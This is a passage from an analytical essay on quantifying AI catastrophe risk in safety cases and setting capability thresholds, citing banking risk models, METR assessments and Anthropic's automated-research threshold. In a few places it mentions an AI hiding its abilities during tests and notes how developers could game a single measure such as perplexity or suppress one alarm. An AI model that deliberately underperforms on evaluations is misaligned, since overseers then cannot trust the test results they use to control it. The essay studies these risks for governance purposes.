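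*An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a bank with eight types of loss, each with the same heavy-tailed distribution. The total loss that the bank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding could be anywhere from 31 to 465, depending on how the losses are related. If all eight rise and fall together, it is 245. Many banks treat that figure as the upper limit and then deduct 10% to 30% for diversification, but the true figure could be almost twice as high.

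Value at risk is higher in the worst case than when losses rise and fall together, because it depends only on how often the total passes a certain level. When all the losses peak at once, the total in a few years is far above that level, but the excess doesn't raise the value at risk. If a huge loss of one type instead coincides with moderately large losses of the others, the total can reach about 465 in all of the worst years.

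Embrechts and colleagues conclude that banks must explain where a diversification deduction comes from. An AI developer that multiplies three 10% failure rates to get 0.1% should do the same, because it has in effect taken a 99% deduction.

The cautious assumption about dependence also differs between parts of a safety case. Layers of protection are least effective if they all fail together, whereas a set of claims that must all be true is most doubtful if the claims would be false in different circumstances. For example, if three such claims each have a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is only 10% if they would all be false in the same circumstances, but 30% if no two would be false at once.

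### Assembling the invented example

The developer in the invented example might try to show that its AI system will cause fewer than 0.01 catastrophes a year. The reference estimate for the one listed pathway is 0.001.

The next figure is the range of estimates across three threat models, from 0.0002 to 0.01. The average of these estimates, using the original weights, is 0.0027. This average already includes the reference estimate of 0.001, so it replaces that estimate and the developer shouldn't add the two.

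If the developer allows a relative entropy of 0.01, the worst case near the reference model is 0.0082. This figure concerns the same listed pathway as the range and overlaps with it. It is an upper bound rather than an expected value, so adding it to an average would be meaningless. The developer can use it to check the list of models. Here it is below the top of the range, so it doesn't raise the highest figure.

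An allowance for unlisted pathways, by contrast, should be added to the average, because expected numbers of catastrophes from separate pathways add up whether or not the pathways are independent. Suppose the developer sets this allowance at 0.003 a year, based on how far reactor accidents exceeded the 1975 prediction when each accident counts once. The total is then 0.0057 a year. Even this total may count some risk twice, because wrong numbers for known pathways may account for part of the excess in reactor accidents.

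Last comes the chance that the argument is flawed. In the earlier calculation this was 5%, made up of about 1% for the theory, 3% for the model and 1% for the arithmetic. The range and the allowance for unlisted pathways are already meant to deal with errors in the model, so only about 2% should remain. If the risk given a flaw is 2% a year, the total is

$$0.98 \times 0.0057 + 0.02 \times 0.02 \approx 0.006 \text{ a year.}$$

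The table shows where the overlaps are. "Level only" means the step doesn't include the error, but its figure is high enough to cover it.

| Error | Range across three models | Worst case near the reference | Unlisted pathways | Flawed argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many attackers (0.01) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Correlated safeguard failures (0.005) | Level only | Level only | No | Yes |
| Missing power grid pathway (0.003) | Level only | Level only | Yes | Yes |
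| Mistake in the arithmetic | If small | If small | No | Yes |

The last column covers every error, because "the argument is flawed" describes all of them. The developer will count the same doubts twice unless they limit this column to errors that the other steps leave out.

Double counting matters most when a cautious analyst applies each step to the result of the one before. The worst of the three models gives 0.01. The worst case within a relative entropy of 0.01 of that model is about 0.027. Multiplying by 4.1, the ratio for reactor accidents, gives 0.11, and including a 5% chance of a flaw brings the estimate to about 0.106, more than a hundred times the headline estimate. Barrieu and Scandolo warn that loose bounds can lead to bad decisions. In one of their examples, a bank would multiply its expected shortfall by 4 to 8 under a rough bound, but by only 3 to 4 under the exact bound.

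The developer shouldn't be too quick to remove overlaps, however, since two different errors can both be real. If there are many attackers and safeguards also fail more often when the AI's help is decisive, the risk is 0.05 a year, which is higher than any figure in the table. The best way to tell a real combination from double counting is to write it down as a threat model and calculate its risk. The stacked figure isn't useful if nobody can describe a world in which it would be right.

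### A report with separate lines

If the developer published only the total of 0.006, readers would not see that half of it is an allowance taken from nuclear power. It would be better to list each figure on its own line and describe what kind of number it is.

| Line | Catastrophes a year | Kind of number | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference estimate | 0.001 | Estimate | Four inputs and their independence |
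| Range across models | 0.0002 to 0.01 | Spread | Who chose the models |
| Average across models | 0.0027 | Estimate | The weights |
| Worst case near the reference | 0.0082 | Ceiling | The relative entropy allowed |
| Unlisted pathways | 0.003 | Policy figure | The record of reactor accidents |
| Remaining flaw in the argument | No rate (2% chance) | Judgement | Confidence in the theory and arithmetic |

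The last line has no rate because nobody knows how high the risk would be if there were a flaw. The developer can instead report that the total stays below 0.01 unless that risk exceeds about 22% a year. It should also report that many attackers combined with correlated safeguard failures would be enough to exceed the limit.

Under each line, the developer should list the open defeaters and any assumption that several lines share. All three threat models use the same 5% chance of decisive help. If the AI had hidden some of its ability in tests and the true chance were 15%, every model's estimate would triple, and the range would become 0.0006 to 0.03. The published range doesn't account for this possibility, because all three models would share the error. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities would need the same kind of note.

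Wording also matters because the decision-maker may not be a specialist. Barrett and colleagues advise describing risks in negative terms, because people accept more risk when told that something has a 90% chance of going well than when told it has a 10% chance of going badly. So "there is a 1 in 50 chance that this argument is wrong in a way we haven't allowed for" is better than "we are 98% confident".

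### False precision and cases written to pass

Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view. They also cite a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who found that the inventors of these methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing whether they work, and that some methods give implausible results.

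A precise number can also look like evidence when it is closer to a negotiated figure. Embrechts and colleagues quote a former employee of the British bank HBOS, who recalled asking an outside adviser how often a certain event would happen. The adviser said once in 100,000 years. The bank rejected that figure and submitted once in 10,000 years, and the event happened a year and a half later. The employee thought the estimate might still have been right and that "the 10,000th year was so near". Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a more serious example. Engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

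The usual reply is that verbal estimates rest on the same assumptions but make them harder to see. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that this contributed to the failure. Similarly, two readers could agree with Anthropic's step from "very low" to "low" while disagreeing tenfold about the risk. Verbal estimates also still require assuming independence. If Anthropic had put numbers on the four lines of evidence behind its "very unlikely", a reader could have tested how much the conclusion depended on that assumption.

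This reply convincingly justifies showing the calculation, but not trusting the result. Bloomfield and Rushby give the calculated confidence in a top claim little weight as an absolute figure, and use it mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. In the invented example, nobody should trust the figure of 0.006 to within a factor of several. But the calculation shows that a fourth safeguard with the same weakness is nearly worthless, which the word "low" could not convey.

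The concern about cases written to pass is harder to answer. Feakins and colleagues call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". They discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is good practice, but it doesn't remove the incentive to produce a favourable document.

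When approval depends on a numerical limit, developers have a stronger incentive to understate risk, because they can lower the average estimate just by changing the weights on the threat models. A developer that describes risk only in words can also understate it by choosing milder words, and outsiders are less likely to notice. If a regulator sets a numerical limit, the outside body that chooses the threat models should also fix the weights and the allowance for unlisted pathways in advance. The regulator should also pay reviewers for the time they spend looking for defeaters (reasons the safety case might be wrong), whether or not the case passes.

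## Setting capability thresholds with a margin for model error

Developers seldom have time to write a full safety case before each decision about an AI system, so they more often check whether a test result exceeds a capability threshold. Whoever sets the threshold relies on a threat model to decide how much ability is dangerous, even though the threshold looks simpler than a risk estimate because it contains no probability of catastrophe.

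### Two models behind each threshold

A developer needs one model to infer a system's capabilities from its test score, and another to estimate the harm those capabilities could cause.

A test score can understate a system's ability if users give the system better tools or more attempts than the testers did, or if it held back during the test. A test also stops being informative once the system solves nearly all of it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November, the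 capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A threat model describes how a system's abilities could lead to harm. It determines the *danger level*, the ability at which a system becomes too risky without stronger safeguards. The danger level can fall while the system stays the same, for example if laboratory equipment gets cheaper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Ten scored 10% or less on monitoring external changes of this kind.

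### A margin that covers only the test

Suppose a developer's threat model puts the danger level at 100 on some scale of ability, and its system scores 80. The test has a standard error of 5. The developer allows 5 more points for ability that the test failed to draw out, and 6 for growth before the next test. At 95% confidence, the upper estimate is

$$80 + 1.645 \times 5 + 5 + 6 \approx 99,$$

so the system passes.

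The margin allows for error in the system's score of 80, but not in the danger level of 100, which assumes that attackers are beginners who need help with every step. Another analyst expects attackers with some training, who need help only with the hardest step, and sets the danger level at 90. The same system then fails by 9 points. Better testing wouldn't make it pass, because even with a standard error of zero, its upper estimate would be 91.

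If the developer gives the two threat models weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it can work out how likely the system is to be past the danger level by the next test. Its best guess for the system's ability by then is $80 + 5 + 6 = 91$, and with a standard error of 5 the chance of exceeding 100 is 3.6% and the chance of exceeding 90 is 58%. The average is

$$0.8 \times 0.036 + 0.2 \times 0.58 \approx 14\%.$$

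Four fifths of this comes from the rival threat model.

### What the rules and company policies require

The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
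- the assessment itself, such as tests that don't draw out a system's full ability, or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which attackers might get around

The allowances for growth and undetected ability in the example fit this list well. An error in the danger level arguably counts as uncertainty in the assessment, but the Code doesn't explicitly mention it or say how large the margin should be. A company could therefore keep a margin like the one in the example and plausibly claim to comply. The reference to past accuracy is the most promising part, because it gives a company that has been wrong before a reason to keep a larger margin, much as the Basel backtest does for banks.

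Company policies give outsiders little information for checking a danger level. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Meta describes threat scenarios for each outcome it wants to prevent, and xAI lists five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. No company published probabilities or severities for its risk models, and none showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk at a level it had defined as tolerable.

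These scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, and it scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. But the lack of published reasoning matters even if the internal work is good, because outsiders can't tell whether a company considered a danger level of 90 before choosing 100.

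Companies set capability thresholds differently, as their thresholds for automated AI research show. The table gives Anthropic's current threshold as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it, and the versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds that Stelling and colleagues reviewed.

| Policy | Speed of AI progress that meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two years of baseline progress in one year, observed or expected |
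| OpenAI, 2025 | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Substantially faster than historical rates |

A developer whose progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold and be far below OpenAI's. The two are not directly comparable, because OpenAI promises to halt further development at its threshold, whereas Anthropic takes less drastic measures at its own. DeepMind removed the only number when it moved from version 2.0 to 3.0, so an outsider could no longer tell whether a doubling would count. Version 3.0 also lets DeepMind consider how much risk it adds compared with its competitors, so the danger level can rise because a competitor was careless.

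Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but don't meet the new threshold. In the invented example, this is like moving the danger level from 90 to 100 when the upper estimate is 99. The new wording may reflect a better threat model, but a developer that raises a threshold as its systems approach it should publish the evidence that the old one was too strict.

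### The threshold for automated research

An AI system that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available to make its successors safe, even if the developer never releases it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, which was its most capable model in August. A company that checks a capability threshold only before a public release would not check such a model.

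In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR noted in its updated review. In May, METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate. Although METR agreed with the low rating, it also objected that the argument overlooked models that speed up research substantially before they can automate it fully. A larger survey would not have fixed this omission.

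The policy that took effect in July covers both possibilities. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet the threshold without such a model if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. In that case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

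Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

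In November, METR concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. So the two sides disagreed less about the facts than about how to report an estimate that was almost exactly at the threshold.

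METR's wider assessment, published the same day, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for this factor, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the range is a 95% interval and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, an estimate would have to be below about 1.4 to give 95% confidence that the true factor is below 2.

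Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models are included and which baseline is used. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump when the Mythos models arrived. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. If an index of capabilities now rises by 28 points a year, progress is twice as fast as a baseline of 14 points a year, but only 1.75 times as fast as a baseline of 16. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

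### Why a doubling is larger than it sounds

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The essay also explains why doubling progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers.

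Suppose a model's capability depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms $M$. Their growth rates, $g_C$ and $g_M$, then add up to the rate of progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, the growth of $M$ has to rise by a factor of

$$\frac{2(g_C + g_M) - g_C}{g_M} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_M}.$$

This is 2.5 if compute grows half as fast as efficiency, and 3 if they grow equally fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

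Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. The researchers would therefore have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, and notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12.

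The exact figure depends heavily on the square root. If progress rose with labour to the power of 0.7, a factor of 2.5 would need researchers to be 3.7 times as productive rather than 6.3. Staff estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence. But progress doesn't speed up by the same factor as productivity, and the threshold refers to the progress of AI capabilities. A survey in which staff say they work four times as fast therefore doesn't show that the company has passed a threshold of 2. Anthropic's policy also distinguishes productivity from progress.

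### Meeting a threshold on expected progress

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it described the threshold in its filings for investors. Zinner compares three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
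- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

The day before the last of these, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

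Counting expected progress is a sensible way to set an early trigger. Anthropic can measure a model's capability only after the research that produced it, so a company that waits for an observed doubling will act too late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't identify the models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

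It is also unclear how much the decision changed, which matters because an early trigger is useful only if effective action follows. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy for this situation includes recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for threats from insiders (including AI systems), and testing models more systematically for misalignment. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

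### Earlier triggers and expiry dates

The most common remedy for late warnings is to set the warning level lower. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set it a factor of six below the danger level in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and required tests at every fourfold increase. DeepMind has used "alert thresholds" that are meant to warn the company if a system could reach a danger level before the next round of tests. Both margins allow for growth between tests, but they don't allow for a danger level that was set too high unless the company makes the gap larger than growth requires.

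An expiry date deals with growth more directly. In the invented example, the upper estimate without the growth allowance is about 93. An allowance of 6 points over the three months until the next test is 2 points a month, so the result is valid for about 3.4 months. If AI research speeds up and the system gains 4 points a month, the result expires after 1.7 months, and the upper estimate at the next test would be 105 instead of 99. Doubling the pace of research would therefore turn a pass into a failure, even if the threat model is right.

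The threat model should have an expiry date too. If cheaper equipment takes one point a month off the capability level at which the system becomes dangerous, and the system gains two points a month, the test result stays valid for only 2.3 months. Retesting the system would not reveal that the dangerous level had fallen.

Proxies for capability go out of date in the same way. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for large developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations. It added that dangerous models may in time need less compute, so lawmakers may have to switch to a threshold based on capabilities. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a model trained just under the limit would be as capable as one trained with eight times as much compute today. A law with a fixed compute limit should therefore specify when the limit must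 be reviewed.

### Triggers on surprise

Before each test, a developer could also publish the score it expects. A result far above that forecast would trigger a review of the threat model, even if the system was still below the threshold. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know the danger level.

The automated-research case would have set off such a trigger under some forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, far below METR's estimate of about 2. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks those who were had made an earlier mistake. Whether a result counts as a surprise depends on whose forecast the developer uses, and a developer that forecasts very fast progress will never be surprised. The developer would do better to use outside forecasters, provided they commit to their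 forecasts in advance.

The test also has to be precise. In the example, the developer expects the score to rise from 80 to 86. Each score has a standard error of 5, so the change has a standard error of about 7, and only a score above 97.6 would be surprising at the 95% level. If growth had doubled to 12 points, the trigger would detect this only 21% of the time. If each score had a standard error of 1, the trigger would detect it more than 99% of the time. Surprise triggers are therefore more useful for averages over many tasks than for a single difficult test.

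### False alarms and several thresholds

Lower triggers and surprise triggers cause more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests for four kinds of danger four times a year, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 56%. Each false alarm delays useful work, and after several, staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

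A developer might also respond by changing the rule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold and the crossing seems harmless, AI companies will modify the threshold or find a way around it. He would prefer them to honour it even then, because otherwise the threshold isn't a commitment. He is right about thresholds that trigger easily adopted measures. But if crossing one means stopping development, a company will be under great pressure to reinterpret it, and a false alarm could discredit the threshold altogether.

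Where to set a threshold depends partly on the cost of the response it triggers. If a measure costs $K$ and prevents a loss of $L$ whenever the system is past the danger level, it is worth taking when the chance that the system is past that level exceeds $K/L$. Suppose the loss is 20, closer monitoring costs 1 and a pause costs 10. The developer should then start closer monitoring when the chance exceeds 5% and pause when it exceeds 50%.

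| Danger level | Score at which monitoring starts | Score at which a pause starts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 89 |
| 90 | 71 | 79 |
| 100 or 90, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 75 | 88 |

The developer's system, with its score of 80, would need closer monitoring but not a pause. Allowing for the rival threat model lowers the threshold for closer monitoring by about 5 points and hardly changes the threshold for a pause. The margin for model error therefore depends on which response the threshold triggers. Always using the lowest danger level that anyone has proposed would be another form of maxmin, and one far-fetched threat model could determine the threshold just as easily.

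According to gentic news's *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had met its lower threshold for biological weapons but not the higher one, and applied protections for both. The extra protections were cautious, but the policy didn't require them. Writing intermediate levels into the policy would make this caution a public commitment, which would be harder to abandon when a competitor gets ahead.

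### When one measure decides

A threshold that depends on a single measure gives developers a reason to game that measure. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about a proposal for such a threshold. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using *perplexity* as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

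Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ words (or parts of words) that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive when ordinary benchmarks are saturated, because it takes little compute to calculate and keeps improving long after a model has solved every task in them.

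Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks and can become far more capable without predicting text any better.

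Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning seems the strongest, because it applies even if no one cheats. Perplexity may track ability well as long as companies train their models in roughly the same way, but a limit based on perplexity would change how they train, and perplexity would then stop tracking ability. A company could also deliberately make its model's perplexity look high by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. Even if the perplexity figures were honest, setting the danger level would still require a threat model, because high perplexity doesn't rule out an attack.

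Several measures are harder to game than one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people can oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These describe the research process more than the danger of any model, but a company would struggle to distort all three unnoticed, especially with outside evaluators working on site.

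Like any other trigger, a rule for combining measures trades missed problems against false alarms. Suppose each of three independent measures detects a real problem 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the developer acts on a single alarm, it detects 94% of problems but has false alarms 14% of the time. If it waits for two, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but it detects only 65% of problems. One alarm should therefore be enough for closer monitoring, while two would be a more reasonable requirement for a pause. Requiring two alarms also makes the rule easier to game, because a company that can suppress one of the measures reduces the detection rate to 36%.
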